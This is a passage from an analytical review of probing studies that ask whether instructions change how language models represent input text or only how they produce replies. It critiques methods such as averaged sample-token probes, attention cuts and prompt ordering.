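The output tokens correlated better with behaviour than the sample tokens did in every task. But the correlations for the sample tokens are all positive, and the one for BLiMP is not negligible. The pooled figure of −0.15 makes the sample tokens look less relevant than they are within any one task. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the within-task correlations rank items and the pooled one ranks combinations of model, task and prompt. Still, the pooled figure depends partly on differences between tasks that have little to do with how models use what they encode. For example, the sample tokens held a lot of answer information in BLiMP and ToM but little in EWOK. Doing well on EWOK and badly on ToM therefore lowers the pooled correlation, even if better encoding goes with better replies within each task.

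Waldis and colleagues conclude that the gap between the two stages is widest for tasks that need knowledge or reasoning, in which they include ToM, and narrower for tasks that depend on surface form. The figures fit this only loosely. ToM has the smallest difference in the table, and they treat it as a special case because both of its correlations are weak. StereoSet, which they class as a surface task, has almost the same difference as oLMpics. Most of the contrast comes from EWOK and BLiMP. On their project page, Waldis and colleagues report a τ of 0.85 between output-token information and behaviour across tasks, but five tasks are few for such a comparison.

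Probe accuracy can be weakly linked to performance even when a model is given no instructions. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) tested 32 models on BLiMP, where a model passed an item if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than the ungrammatical one. The accuracy of syntax probes varied from model to model, but it did not clearly predict which models passed more items. The weak correlation at the sample tokens could therefore reflect a general gap between probing and behaviour. It would be evidence about instructions only if the gap were wider when a model follows one.

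When a sample-token probe and the model's reply disagreed, the most common case was a correct probe and a wrong reply. This happened most in the lower layers. Waldis and colleagues take this to mean that models can encode the correct judgement but then fail to select the right word. They may be right, but the comparison favours the probe, which learns from thousands of labelled items. It can pick up any regularity in the dataset that correlates with the right answer, including ones the model has no reason to use in its reply.

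### An unrelated question and swapped labels

Waldis and colleagues ran two further checks on the instruction-first prompt. In one, they asked a question irrelevant to the task: whether the text contained the letter "a" a certain number of times. The probes' target stayed the same, so a BLiMP probe still had to recover whether the sentence was grammatical. Its accuracy fell by 10 points at the output tokens and by 2 at the sample tokens.

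This is the only comparison in the study that paired the same texts with a different question, so it is the closest to the Ali case. It supports the general pattern, since a model counting letters still encoded nearly as much about grammar or plausibility as one judging them. The 2-point loss is small, but larger than any variation among the three ordinary prompts at the sample tokens. Perhaps an irrelevant question interferes slightly with what the model encodes, even though a relevant one adds almost nothing.

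The fall at the output tokens is less informative, because we would expect some loss of information about the correct answer there whatever the instruction did to the rest of the computation. For example, if a model replies "yes" because a sentence contains three instances of "a", that reply doesn't help predict whether the sentence is grammatical.

The other check kept the task the same but made the answer harder to express. Models had to say "no" for a positive judgement and "yes" for a negative one, either for all items or for a random selection. In other versions, they had to answer "apple" or "banana", or use a randomly chosen pair of words. Swapping "yes" and "no" for all items lowered accuracy by up to 20.9 points. According to the paper's text, answer information changed little at either the sample or the output tokens, which suggests that the models still had the judgement but failed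 to translate it into the requested word. However, according to the figure caption, information at the output tokens was substantially affected in this check too, a conflict that does not affect the result for the sample tokens.

### How much follows from stability at the sample tokens

The best-supported conclusion is that placing the instruction before the text adds very little information about the correct answer that a linear probe can recover from the averaged sample tokens. The sample tokens could still encode which instruction was given, or encode the same answer in a different way, without affecting this result.

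A more specific weakness is that the probe receives the average of the vectors over the sample tokens. In the EWOK item about Ali and Wei, the plausible and implausible versions are identical up to the last word, which is either "parent" or "child". Under the same prompt, the causal mask makes every vector before that word the same in both versions, so only the vectors for the final word and any punctuation after it can differ. The average covers a dozen or so tokens, most of which can't help the probe distinguish the two versions.

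A linear probe can partly compensate by giving a faint signal a large weight. But the uninformative tokens still vary from item to item, with different names, ages and relations, which makes the signal harder to find. If an instruction to judge plausibility sharpened the encoding of "child" and left the rest of the sentence unchanged, only a fraction of that change would appear in the average.

In the BLiMP example the two versions differ from the second word on, so nearly every token can carry the answer. This may partly explain why BLiMP had more answer information at the sample tokens than EWOK did. It can't be the whole explanation, because ToM also had a lot, and in the banana story the decisive phrase comes at the end. *Not One Belief* (2026), a study of how models hold on to an answer over a conversation, gives another reason to look at single positions, citing earlier work in which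 signals of truthfulness were concentrated in the exact tokens of the answer. Probing the last sample token, or the first token at which the two versions differ, would show whether the instruction has a local effect that is hidden by averaging.

Averaging also affects the two stages differently. A sample has many tokens and a reply has one, so a change at one position is diluted in the sample but fully visible in the reply. Waldis and colleagues recognise that this makes absolute accuracies incomparable, so they compare only how much each one shifts. But dilution can also reduce the shifts, so part of the difference between 0.7 and 2.2 points could come from the number of tokens in the average.

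Both of those figures are small. Probe accuracy varied about three times as much on the output tokens as on the sample tokens, but the difference is only one and a half points, and Waldis and colleagues give no margin of error for either figure. The unrelated question produced a much clearer contrast, of 10 points against 2.

They use selectivity checks to answer the objection that the probes memorised their training items, and more flexible probes to answer the objection that linear probes missed a change. They still accept that some of the stability could reflect the limits of what linear probes can detect. None of these checks addresses the averaging, because the more flexible probes received the same averaged vectors.

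### Is the output probe recovering the reply itself?

In the lowest layer, the representation of an emitted "yes" contains little besides the learned vector for that word, so any probe can distinguish it from "no". If Waldis and colleagues applied their probe to this token, the probe's input includes the model's reply, and its accuracy will rise and fall with the accuracy of the replies, regardless of how the model formed them.

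Suppose that a model always answers "yes" or "no", that half of the items call for each, and that the output representation contains nothing but the word. If a share a of the replies is correct, the best a retrained probe can do is

accuracy = max(a, 1 − a)

Models that are right 66% and 63% of the time give probe accuracies of 66% and 63%. As long as models do better than chance, the measures of answer information and behaviour are equal, so τ between them is exactly 1.

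*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) avoids generated tokens for this reason. It argues that probing them mixes up the information a model has with what it is already committed to saying. It instead probes the last token of the prompt, before the model generates a reply. Any information a linear probe can find there after the final layer is also available to the model when it generates its first token.

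Waldis and colleagues don't state outright which of the two positions they used. They write that they averaged over the output tokens and that each output is a single token, so they probably probed the emitted word. *Aligned Probing* (Waldis, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study with the same first author, supports this reading. It examined how models encode toxic language and extracted representations of the generated text while the model was producing it. However, the instruction study describes the early layers at the output tokens as not yet committed to generation, which would be odd if the word were already there.

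The pattern across layers suggests that the output probe was applied to the emitted word, not to the last position of the prompt. The probe agreed with the model's replies most in the early layers and less in later ones. At an emitted "yes" or "no", the early layers mainly represent the word itself, so the probe repeats the model's reply, including its mistakes. In later layers, the token's representation again includes information from the sample, so the probe can be right where the reply was wrong. At the last position of the prompt, agreement should instead rise across layers. The token there is usually the same formatting marker for every item, so the lowest layers would give a probe almost no information to distinguish items, and the probe would improve as the marker's representation took in information from the rest of the prompt.

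Two other findings fit this explanation. Cases where the probe and the reply were both wrong were especially common in the early layers of the output tokens and became rarer in later layers. The output probes' predictions also changed little from layer to layer, while those at the sample tokens kept changing. Waldis and colleagues see this stability as a sign that production settles early, but it would also appear if the word's identity remained easy to recover through all the layers.

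If this is right, some of the 0.62 correlation and some of the variation across prompts arise by construction. When a change of prompt makes a model's replies better or worse, answer information at the emitted word will tend to change too. The replies differed by about three points between prompts, similar in size to the 2.2-point spread. In the toxicity study, Waldis, Gautam and colleagues offered much the same explanation for a similar result. Across four nearly identical wordings of a request to continue a text, information about the input's toxicity at the input tokens varied by about 0.001 on a correlation scale, and information about the output's toxicity at the output tokens varied by about 0.02. They attributed the larger figure to variation in what the models wrote.

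The controls for memorisation can't detect this problem. A "yes" in the model's reply doesn't help a probe predict random labels, so the probe would look highly selective even if it had learned only which word the model wrote.

But the probe must use more than the emitted word. A τ of 0.62 is well below 1, and when Waldis and colleagues hid the instruction from everything after it, exact-match accuracy fell by 58 points while answer information at the output tokens fell by only 3. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) gives a clearer example. A small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "YES" to all 1,200 items in a balanced test of validity, so the right answer couldn't be inferred from the word itself. A probe on the answer token still classified 89.8% of the items correctly, with an AUC (the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen valid item above a randomly chosen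 invalid one) of 0.964. Everything the probe used must have come from the prompt through attention.

The check with swapped labels could have shown how much the word contributes. Swapping "yes" and "no" for every item lowered accuracy from about 66% to about 45% in the worst case. By the formula above, a probe with access only to the word would fall from 66% to 55%. If answer information changed little, it must have come partly from something besides the word, unless some of the models ignored the swap. A model that ignores the swap scores 34% instead of 66%, but its replies contain as much answer information as before. If about two thirds of the results came from such models, average accuracy would fall by roughly 21 points without any loss of answer information. Random word pairs would give a better test, because the same word can stand for "yes" in one item and "no" in the next, but that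 result is unclear because the paper's text and caption conflict.

On the project page, Waldis and colleagues say that probes on sample tokens align with behaviour "up to 35%" and probes on output tokens "up to 60%". They don't define the measure, so we can't tell from these figures how often a probe's verdict matched the model's reply. The measure is unlikely to be the plain share of items on which the two agree. Two unrelated series of balanced yes-or-no answers agree half the time, and two series that are both better than chance should agree more often than that unless their mistakes fall on different items. For agreement to reach only 35% at most, the probe and the model would have to make almost none of their mistakes on the same items. The figures may be correlations written as percentages, since the item-level correlations in the table above average about 0.26 for the sample tokens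 and 0.52 for the output tokens. Or they may count only the items on which both were correct.

Training and testing a probe only on items to which the model replied "yes" would separate the word from the judgement. The word would then be constant, so a probe that could still tell correct replies from incorrect ones would have to be using something else in the representation. Repeating the main comparison at the last token of the prompt would serve the same purpose. The problem would be worse for longer replies, because an average over the output tokens would include everything the model had written so far. Waldis and colleagues chose one-word replies so that the probe and the model would have the same target, and they leave open whether their result extends to open-ended generation or multi-step reasoning.

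## Probing for traces of the instruction itself

Waldis and colleagues trained their probes to recover the correct judgement. A probe can instead learn to predict which instruction the model received, and its accuracy then measures task information.

High probe accuracy is not surprising in itself, because the representation of every token after the instruction picks up a little information from it. How much of the representation changes, and at which tokens, is more useful to know. A change at the last token of the prompt counts as production here, like a change at the output tokens, because the model chooses its first word there.

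### A request to reason step by step

In *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations*, Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) gave instruction-tuned Mistral and Llama models the same questions with and without an added 15-token sentence asking the model to think step by step and show its reasoning before answering. The questions came from the standard tests CommonsenseQA, GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU (exam questions in many subjects). For each version, the researchers recorded the vector at the last token of the prompt after every layer.

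They then fitted a linear support vector machine, a classifier that looks for a flat boundary with all the vectors of one kind on one side and the rest on the other. An accuracy of 1.0 means such a boundary exists. The classifier reached 1.0 on the two versions of the questions, and its accuracy rose more sharply across the layers than it did for abstracts from different scientific fields. By this measure, adding a single sentence separated the representations more cleanly than changing the subject from, say, physics to computer science.

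Perfect separation is weaker evidence than it sounds when the space has thousands of dimensions. In d dimensions, a flat boundary can separate d + 1 points in general position even if their labels are random. The vectors in these models have between 3,072 and 5,120 entries, so a few thousand examples could be separable under any labeling. Saglam and colleagues left out two scientific fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts for this reason. A random-label control like Hewitt and Liang's would show how much of the remaining separability comes from the number of dimensions.

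Even if the separation is genuine, the position of the measurement makes it a finding about production. Saglam and colleagues suggest that the request narrows the range of likely replies, many of which then open in the same way. In the final layer, that alone could produce a perfect boundary. Let uₐ and u_b be the vectors that the model uses to score two possible first words, a and b. Leaving aside a rescaling that doesn't affect the sign, the model prefers a to b whenever

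(uₐ − u_b) · h > 0

Suppose the request makes "Let's" more likely than "The" as the first word of the reply to every question, and "The" is more likely without the request. Then uₐ − u_b already separates the two sets of vectors, and the classifier may have detected only how the reply begins. This argument doesn't apply directly to earlier layers, but even in those layers the last token can collect information from the instruction without any change at the question's tokens.

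Saglam and colleagues also tested whether the difference affects the reply. They took the vector from the centre of one cluster to the centre of the other and added it at the final token of prompts without the request. The models then reliably answered in a step-by-step style. They call this preliminary causal evidence, and it suggests that the trace at this position can change the form of the reply.

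A trace that a classifier can detect doesn't always have such an effect. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used worked examples instead of written instructions to give Gemma 3 models tasks, such as producing the opposite of a word. After at least one complete example, linear classifiers could identify the model's task, out of 14, almost perfectly from formatting tokens throughout the prompt, such as "Q" and the colon after it. Differences in vocabulary between the tasks may have helped, but accuracy stayed high among tasks that shared their vocabulary.

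The researchers then copied representations from these tokens into the same layer and the matching token of a run without examples. Copying the colon immediately before the answer usually restored the task, most successfully in the middle layers, but on two counting tasks it recovered less than half of the accuracy that 32 examples gave. Copying the other formatting tokens restored almost nothing on most tasks, even at the best layer for each token.

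Information about the task was available at many positions, but usually only a position just before the answer could restore the task by itself. Li and colleagues describe the more persistent representation of task identity as inert, which is slightly stronger than their test allows, because representations that do nothing alone could still matter in combination. But their result does show that being able to read the task off a token is weak evidence that the model uses the information there.

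### The same sentence under six tasks

Unlike the measurements above, Ling and Fyshe (2026) measured at the words of the input text itself. For *Investigating Task Modulation in Reading Through Large Language Models*, a poster for the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, they gave several language models the same sentences with prompts for six language tasks, and extracted the representations of each sentence's words at every layer. They want to use the method later to study human readers, whose brain activity differs between, for example, counting the words of a sentence and translating it.

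Differences between the tasks emerged in the lower layers. The abstract doesn't specify whether the task came before the sentence in the prompt, but in a decoder-only model these differences could arise only if it did. Differences in the lower layers are also better evidence about reading, because the upper layers at a word are more involved in predicting what comes next.

Ling and Fyshe measured the differences with the participation ratio, which estimates how many dimensions a set of vectors effectively occupies. If λᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal direction, then

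PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²)

If the variance is equal in ten directions and zero elsewhere, the ratio is 10. If one of those directions has 90% of the variance and the other nine share the rest equally, it drops to about 1.2.

A change in the participation ratio is more informative than a classifier's success at naming the task. A pure label would add the same vector to every word, which would shift all the vectors without changing their variance in any direction. The ratio would then stay the same, provided that the researchers computed it from variances around the average, as is usual. A change in the ratio therefore means that the task also affected how the words differ from each other. It doesn't show whether the information the task calls for became easier to find. The ratio also stays the same when all the vectors rotate together, so an unchanged ratio doesn't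 rule out a real change.

More than 60% of the information in the representations remained common to the tasks even in the final layers, although the abstract doesn't explain how Ling and Fyshe measured this share. The task could still have a sizeable effect, but the figure describes the layers that matter least for the reply, since later tokens cannot draw on a word's final-layer representation. Oota, Jindal and colleagues (2025) found a similar overlap in generated replies in *Correlating Instruction-Tuning (in Multi-Modal Models) with Vision-Language Processing (in the Brain)*. The representations of replies to different instructions about an image mostly explained the same part of the variation in people's brain activity.

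Probes could still recover sentence features unrelated to the task. This fits with the letter-counting check by Waldis and colleagues, which hardly reduced answer information at the sample tokens.

Ling and Fyshe also replaced the written instructions with soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors optimised until the model does a task well and which need not correspond to any words. Soft prompts increased the divergence between tasks and reduced the shared information. They also made task-irrelevant features harder to decode, as one would expect if the model were reading more selectively. So the weaker effect of plain-language instructions doesn't seem to be a limit of the architecture, since the right input can make a model encode the same words quite differently. The abstract gives no accuracies and doesn't name the models, so it's impossible to tell from it how much weaker the effect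 is.

### Which hidden states carry the instruction's effect

Engineers faced the same question when building text embeddings. An embedding is a single vector that represents a whole text, and programs compare texts by how close their vectors are. Most embeddings reflect overall similarity, but a user may care about only one aspect of it. "I love cats" and "I love dogs" should be close together if the question is whether the writers love animals, and further apart if it is which animals they love.

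Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Answer is All You Need*, looked for hidden states that are sensitive to instructions. They compared several options in the last layer of Llama-2-7B-chat, including the average over the prompt tokens and the average over the generated tokens. The average over the generated tokens scored higher on three tests of instruction sensitivity combined. Averaging over the prompt and the reply together gave no further improvement.

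One of the tests shows particularly clearly what an instruction has to change. Each item contains three remarks. The first has the same intent as the second but the same emotion as the third. Under an instruction about intent, the first remark should be closer to the second, and under an instruction about emotion, it should be closer to the third. An embedding that ignores the instruction gives the same distances both times, so it gets exactly one of the two comparisons right. If it is right about intent on a share p of the items, it is right about emotion on the remaining 1 − p. The score is the harmonic mean of the two shares:

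2p(1 − p) / (p + (1 − p)) = 2p(1 − p)

This can't exceed 50%. With ordinary distance, a pure label doesn't help either, because adding the same vector to all three remarks doesn't change the distances between them.

The embedding model E5, which received no instruction, scored 30.2%. Instructor, an earlier system that puts the instruction before the text, scored 48.0%, still below the highest possible score for an embedding that ignores instructions. Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B to give very short answers to about 200,000 questions about texts, and called the result InBedder. Its last-layer vector at the last prompt token, where the model chooses the first word of its answer, scored 89.7%. So in this model, the instruction clearly changed which texts had similar vectors at that position.

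The template for InBedder puts the text before the instruction, so in Llama-2 the causal mask keeps the instruction from affecting the vectors at the text. An average over such a prompt can reflect the instruction only through the tokens after the text, so it was bound to be at a disadvantage. The paper's title and results both suggest that the answer side carries the instruction's effect, but the prompt format partly determined this in advance. The average's weakness is not evidence about what would happen at the text's own tokens if the instruction came first.

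Two other models in the study avoid this problem, but neither provides a clean test. RoBERTa has no causal mask, and its best embeddings also came from the answer positions, where they scored 91.1% on intent and emotion. However, Peng and colleagues had trained it to fill in the answer at those same positions. Instructor can use the instruction while encoding the text and still showed little sensitivity to it, but its developers trained it for general similarity tasks. Peng and colleagues attribute the low sensitivity to the limited variety of its training instructions. The study shows that the answer side is a good place to look for an embedding that follows instructions, but leaves open whether an instruction placed first changes how a decoder-only model represents the text.

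### Writing one thing while representing another

In the experiments so far, different instructions usually called for different replies, so a difference at the last prompt token or in the reply may only reflect the model preparing the words it will write. Lindsey (2026) held the reply constant in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models from the Claude 3 generation to Opus 4.1.

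The prompt asked the model to write a particular sentence and nothing else. One version also told the model to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", while writing, and a second version told it not to. Lindsey made a concept vector for each word from the model's activations when asked about that word. Lindsey then measured the cosine between this vector and the model's activations at each token of the sentence, in layers spread evenly through each model, as an indication of how strongly the model represented the concept. The cosines with vectors for other, unrelated words served as a baseline.

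Every model represented the word above baseline when told to think about it, and more strongly than when told not to. The gap typically appeared in the second half of the layers and narrowed towards the end. Within the sentence, it peaked sharply at some tokens, with no obvious pattern. Most models still represented the word above baseline when told not to think about it, so the negative instruction weakened the representation without removing it.

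Both versions contain the word "aquariums", so mentioning it can't explain the gap. But one version is positive and the other negative, and that alone might change how strongly a model represents a nearby word. To test this, Lindsey tried sentences that mention the word positively or negatively without telling Opus 4.1 what to do with it. In one pair, the prompt stated that aquariums exist, or that they don't. In another, the user claimed to think about aquariums often, or not to. These prompts produced a much weaker gap, or none.

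Telling Opus 4.1 that it would be rewarded if it thought about aquariums had nearly the same effect as a direct instruction. When a reward or punishment depended instead on whether *the user* thought about them, the effect was again weaker or absent. Both prompts use the same concept and the same kind of incentive, so the effect seems to depend on what the model is asked to do.

After the middle layers, the concept fell back to baseline by the final layer in Opus 4.1 and other recent models, but it was still above baseline there in the Claude 3 models. Lindsey compares the older pattern to a motor impulse, as if the model were partly preparing to say the word, and calls the newer one "silent". A concept that has faded by the final layer should have little direct influence on the next word, but later tokens can still draw on it from earlier layers.

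Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *Did I See It or Think It?*, ran a version of the test on Gemma-3-27B, an open model that takes images as well as text. The model saw a picture of an object Y and produced the fixed sentence "This is a photo of a Y". The prompt told it to imagine an unrelated object X, told it not to think about X, or gave no such instruction. At layers 37 to 61 of the 62-layer model, the representation of X was stronger under "imagine" than under "do not think" for 95% to 99% of the 150 concepts tested. For an object that the instructions didn't mention, the share was between 35% and 59%, with no consistent advantage for either instruction. These percentages count the concepts that moved in the expected direction, so they show that the effect is reliable but not how large it is.

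This is strong evidence that an instruction can change a model's internal state without changing its output. The model wrote the same words under both instructions, so the words can't account for the difference. But Lindsey thinks the change probably involves mechanisms like those a model would use to talk about the concept, and accepts that it could be a by-product of a tendency to talk about it, despite the instruction to write nothing else.

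Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues describe their result as a change in concept representations while the model processes an image. But like Lindsey, they measured this change at the tokens of the sentence the model wrote, so it is an effect on production in the sense used here. The effect is unusual because the representation at these tokens changed without changing the reply.

It is not yet known whether the same thing happens while the model reads. It might, since the same layers process the prompt and the reply. But formatting markers show where the model's turn begins, and the model may have learned in training to apply an instruction about writing only from that point on. A direct test would put the instruction to think about aquariums before a passage the model only has to read, then measure how strongly the concept is represented at that passage's tokens.

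### Where these results conflict with stable answer information

| Study | What varied in the prompt | Tokens measured | Layers | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saglam and colleagues | A request to reason step by step, or none | Last prompt token | All | Production |
| Li and colleagues | The task that the examples set | Formatting tokens | A range, with the best transfer from the middle | Neither, except for the last colon, which belongs to production |
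| Ling and Fyshe | Six language tasks | Words of the sentence | All | Processing |
| Peng and colleagues | The question about a text | Prompt, reply and last prompt token | Mainly the last | Mostly production |
| Lindsey | Think about a word, or don't | Sentence the model wrote | Evenly spaced, first to last | Production |
| Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues | Imagine an object, or don't think about it | Sentence the model wrote | Clearest at 37 to 61 of 62 | Production |

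Only the poster by Ling and Fyshe reports a change in the vectors at the words of the input text. If that finding is correct, it contradicts the broad reading of *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, that an instruction leaves the representation of the input unchanged. The paper's measurements could still be correct too, because Waldis and colleagues probed only for the correct judgement, and a task could change the spread of the vectors mainly in directions unrelated to grammar.

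There would be a real conflict only if a probe at the words of a sentence recovered its grammaticality clearly better when the model had to judge grammar than when it had another task. For ordinary instructions, the closest result is still the two-point loss under the letter-counting question. The soft prompts suggest a larger effect in the same direction, but they are not instructions that a user could write.

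The evidence that a trace affects the reply comes from interventions by Saglam and colleagues and Li and colleagues at the last token before the answer. None of the studies in this group altered the trace at the words of the text to see whether the reply would change. The task-dependent differences that Ling and Fyshe found at those words might guide the answer, or they might have no effect on it, like most of the task information that Li and colleagues decoded.

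## Hiding the instruction from the input

Preventing the instruction from leaving traces at the sample tokens can show whether those traces matter. Waldis and colleagues do this with a narrow attention cut, which hides the instruction from the sample tokens only. Their full cut hides it from every later token. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

| Cut | Exact-match accuracy | Answer information at output tokens | Answer information at sample tokens |
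|---|---|---|---|
| Full | −58.0 | −3.0 | −0.8 |
| Narrow | −4.0 | Differs by task | −0.8 |

They take the contrast between the two cuts as causal evidence that the model needs the instruction when it replies but mostly doesn't need it while reading the input.

The two figures of 0.8 are effectively one result. Under either cut, the sample tokens can draw on little besides the sample, so their vectors should be almost the same. They could differ only because tokens between the instruction and the sample, such as a line break, might carry information from the instruction under the narrow cut. Since the figures match, any such information made no difference to how well a probe could recover the answer, but it could still have included a label for the task.

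### How much of the 58 points is lost format

Exact-match accuracy was about 66% in unaltered runs, so a fall of 58 points leaves about 8%. Guessing "yes" or "no" would give about 50%. A model that always answered "yes" or "no" could score 8% only by judging most items correctly and then giving the opposite answer, without being instructed to. Most of the replies were much more likely to be neither "yes" nor "no".

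Let v be the share of replies that are a valid "yes" or "no", and a the share of those valid replies that are correct. Then

exact-match accuracy = v × a

If the valid replies were guesses, 50% of them were correct and 16% of all replies were valid. If they were as accurate as before, 66% of them were correct and 12% of all replies were valid. So at least five in six replies probably had the wrong form.

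Waldis and colleagues acknowledge this confound and treat the 58 points only as an upper bound on the loss of task information. But a model that kept the format and lost all ability to judge would fall only from 66% to 50%, so lost judgement explains at most 16 of the 58 points and possibly none.

They also take the 3-point fall in answer information at the output tokens as confirmation that part of the loss is real. But if the output probe partly recovers the word the model has just written, its accuracy would fall anyway once the model stopped writing "yes" and "no".

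A better measure would use the scores that the model gives to possible first words of its reply. Two differences between these scores separate the judgement from the format:

choice margin = score of the right answer − score of the wrong answer

format margin = higher of the scores of "yes" and "no" − highest score of any other word

Suppose the right answer is "yes", and the strongest competitor is "This", as in "This sentence is plausible". The scores below are invented.

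| Run | "yes" | "no" | "This" | Choice margin | Format margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 9 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Format lost | 3 | 1 | 8 | 2 | −5 |
| Judgement lost | 8 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Exact-match scoring counts the second run as an error, even though the model prefers "yes" to "no" as strongly as before.

*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) uses margins of this kind to follow how a model works out a task from examples in the prompt. The margin between the right and wrong labels started near zero and became positive after only a few layers. The margin between the task's labels and all other words was strongly negative in the early layers and became positive much later. So within a single normal run, a model can rank the right label above the wrong one well before it ranks either above unrelated words.

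Comparing "yes" with "no" is less informative when the whole instruction is hidden, because only the instruction ties "yes" to "plausible". Without it, the model has no reason to score "yes" higher after a plausible sentence, even if it represents the plausibility well. Hiding only the criterion and leaving the request for "yes" or "no" visible would be more informative. The model would then keep the answer format, and a fall towards 50% would show that it needs to see the criterion when it replies.

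### What the average of four points hides

The narrow cut has less of this problem because the output tokens can still draw on the whole instruction. It lowered accuracy by 4.0 points on average, but the effect varied widely by task. Accuracy fell by 13 points on BLiMP, the grammar task, and rose by 6 points on ToM, where the model checks a claim against a short story. It hardly changed on EWOK and oLMpics, the two tasks that test knowledge and consistency.

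Five changes that average −4.0 add up to −20, and BLiMP and ToM together contribute only −7. Most of the remaining −13 would then have to come from StereoSet. This estimate is rough, because Waldis and colleagues also report falls of 2 to 4 points for the three model families, which would normally average less than 4.0. Still, the average poorly reflects the change on most of the tasks.

Answer information at the sample tokens barely changed on any task. The largest losses were about 2 points, on BLiMP and StereoSet, and they appeared only in the upper layers, where the model has already begun preparing its output. At the output tokens on BLiMP, answer information fell by 4 to 7 points, depending on the layer.

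On BLiMP, hiding the instruction from the sentence harmed the reply far more than it harmed the information a probe could recover from the sentence. If the instruction had helped by making grammatical errors easier to detect in the sentence's vectors, we would expect the probe to lose more than 2 points. The instruction may instead add a label to the sentence's vectors that the output tokens use to find the right information. It could also sharpen the encoding of one decisive word, which the probe would mostly miss because it uses an average over the sentence. Or the intervention may have disrupted the model's computation in a way that has little to do with the instruction.

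Waldis and colleagues think the gain on ToM shows that the instruction interferes with how the model processes the story. If they are right, the instruction changes processing on this task, and that change affects the reply. Even a harmful change doesn't fit well with the "not Processing" in their title.

ToM might instead have risen because hiding the instruction increases the attention weight on everything else, including the earlier sentences of the story. That might help a model track where Carter put the banana, whatever the hidden text was. A good control for both tasks would be to put an irrelevant passage of the same length in front of the sample and hide that instead. If BLiMP still fell and ToM still rose, the instruction's content would not be the cause.

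Programs that run language models store the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache so that they don't have to compute them again. Waldis and colleagues suggest that such a cache could give instruction tokens a lower priority while the model processes the sample, with limited loss of task information. The loss of information may be limited, but on tasks like BLiMP, losing 13 points of accuracy would be a serious drawback.

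### Putting the instruction last

When the instruction comes after the text, the causal mask hides it from the sample tokens. Putting the instruction last is therefore a natural version of the narrow cut that doesn't alter the attention mechanism. It lowered accuracy by about 3 points, close to the 4 points lost with the cut. Putting the instruction first worked best in all three model families.

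But the two versions give different results on BLiMP. Waldis and colleagues describe the effect of order as minor, with the usual order doing slightly better on BLiMP and StereoSet. The narrow cut lowered the BLiMP score by 13 points. In both cases the model encodes the sentence without the instruction, so this alone can't explain the larger loss.

The rest could come from side damage caused by the cut, or from the fact that an instruction placed last can draw on the sentence. The BLiMP instruction runs to dozens of tokens, and each of them can take in information from the sentence while the question is in view. After the narrow cut, the instruction can't draw on the sentence because it comes first, and the sentence can't draw on the instruction because of the cut. Only the few tokens after the sentence can combine information from both.

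Ok and Lee's attention cut, which hid a passage from the answer options after it, raises the same problem. Reply format can't confound this result, because they compared the model's probabilities for the four option letters and didn't need a well-formed reply. Accuracy fell by 25 to 28 points in all three model families they tested. The side damage seems to have been especially large on SciQ, a set of science questions, where accuracy fell from 94.2% to 60.9% under the cut but only to 86.9% when the passage came last. In that order, the model can use the options as it processes the passage, which might explain some of this 26-point difference, but probably not all.

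Ok and Lee's passage-last prompts also test what happens when a model reads with a question in view, although they didn't design them for this. The question and options come before the passage, so the model can draw on them as it processes every word of the passage. A person given the question first would look for the sentence that answers it, but the models did hardly better than with no passage at all. When choosing a letter, they made little use of whatever the question added to their representation of the passage.

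This fits the view that models gain little from an early instruction, at least when the answer depends on options they encoded without the evidence. Unfamiliarity with the order doesn't seem to be the main reason for the gap, since five worked examples in the same order raised accuracy by only 3.1 points, and the gap was almost the same in models with and without instruction tuning.

The gap varied a lot between tests. It was 6.2 points on LogiQA and 7.3 on SciQ, which have short passages, but 24.8 and 20.8 on the two RACE sets, which have much longer ones. Ok and Lee attribute this to length, but the tests differ in other ways too, and the RACE set with the longer passages had the smaller gap. The gap was also about 20 points when the right answer was A, B or C but only 9.9 when it was D. Ok and Lee suggest that D suffers least because it is closest to the passage, though a tendency to choose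 D when unsure would produce the same pattern.

### Giving the text a second pass

If a model loses accuracy because it encoded some text too early, repeating that text later should recover part of the loss. When Ok and Lee repeated the options after the passage, accuracy rose from 54.5% to 62.8%, closing more than half of the gap to the score with the passage first. Copying the options' representations from a passage-first run recovered less, 6 points.

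Leviathan and colleagues' experiments with repeated prompts bear more directly on instructions. They gave models multiple-choice tests with either the question or the options first. Repeating the prompt helped more when the options came first. In that order, a model that sees the prompt only once has to encode the options before it reads the question, so the larger gain suggests that models encode the options better when they have already read the question. The result isn't conclusive about instructions, because a question in such a test supplies facts as well as a task.

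The gains are unlikely to be due to chance. Leviathan and colleagues counted a difference as significant if a test on the paired answers gave a p-value below 0.1. If there were no real effect, about seven of the 70 comparisons would pass that test, split between gains and losses. They found 47 gains and no losses. When the models reasoned step by step, only 5 of 28 comparisons showed a gain and one showed a loss.

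They also cite a 2024 experiment by Shaier, who repeated only the question and found no improvement. We would expect this if the benefit comes from encoding the rest of the prompt again, because the causal mask prevents a second copy of the question from changing the vectors of anything before it. But they also cite work by Xu and colleagues, who found that asking a model to re-read the question improved its reasoning.

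Two prompts made of the same pieces could separate the benefit of having the instruction in view from the benefit of seeing the whole text before encoding it again:

1. Text, instruction, text, instruction
2. Text, text, instruction, instruction

In both prompts, the model can use the complete first copy of the text while reading the second, and the instruction comes at the end. Only the first prompt also lets the model use the instruction while reading the second copy. If the first prompt gave clearly better answers, the model would be benefiting from knowing the task as it reads.

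### Hiding the task from a given layer on

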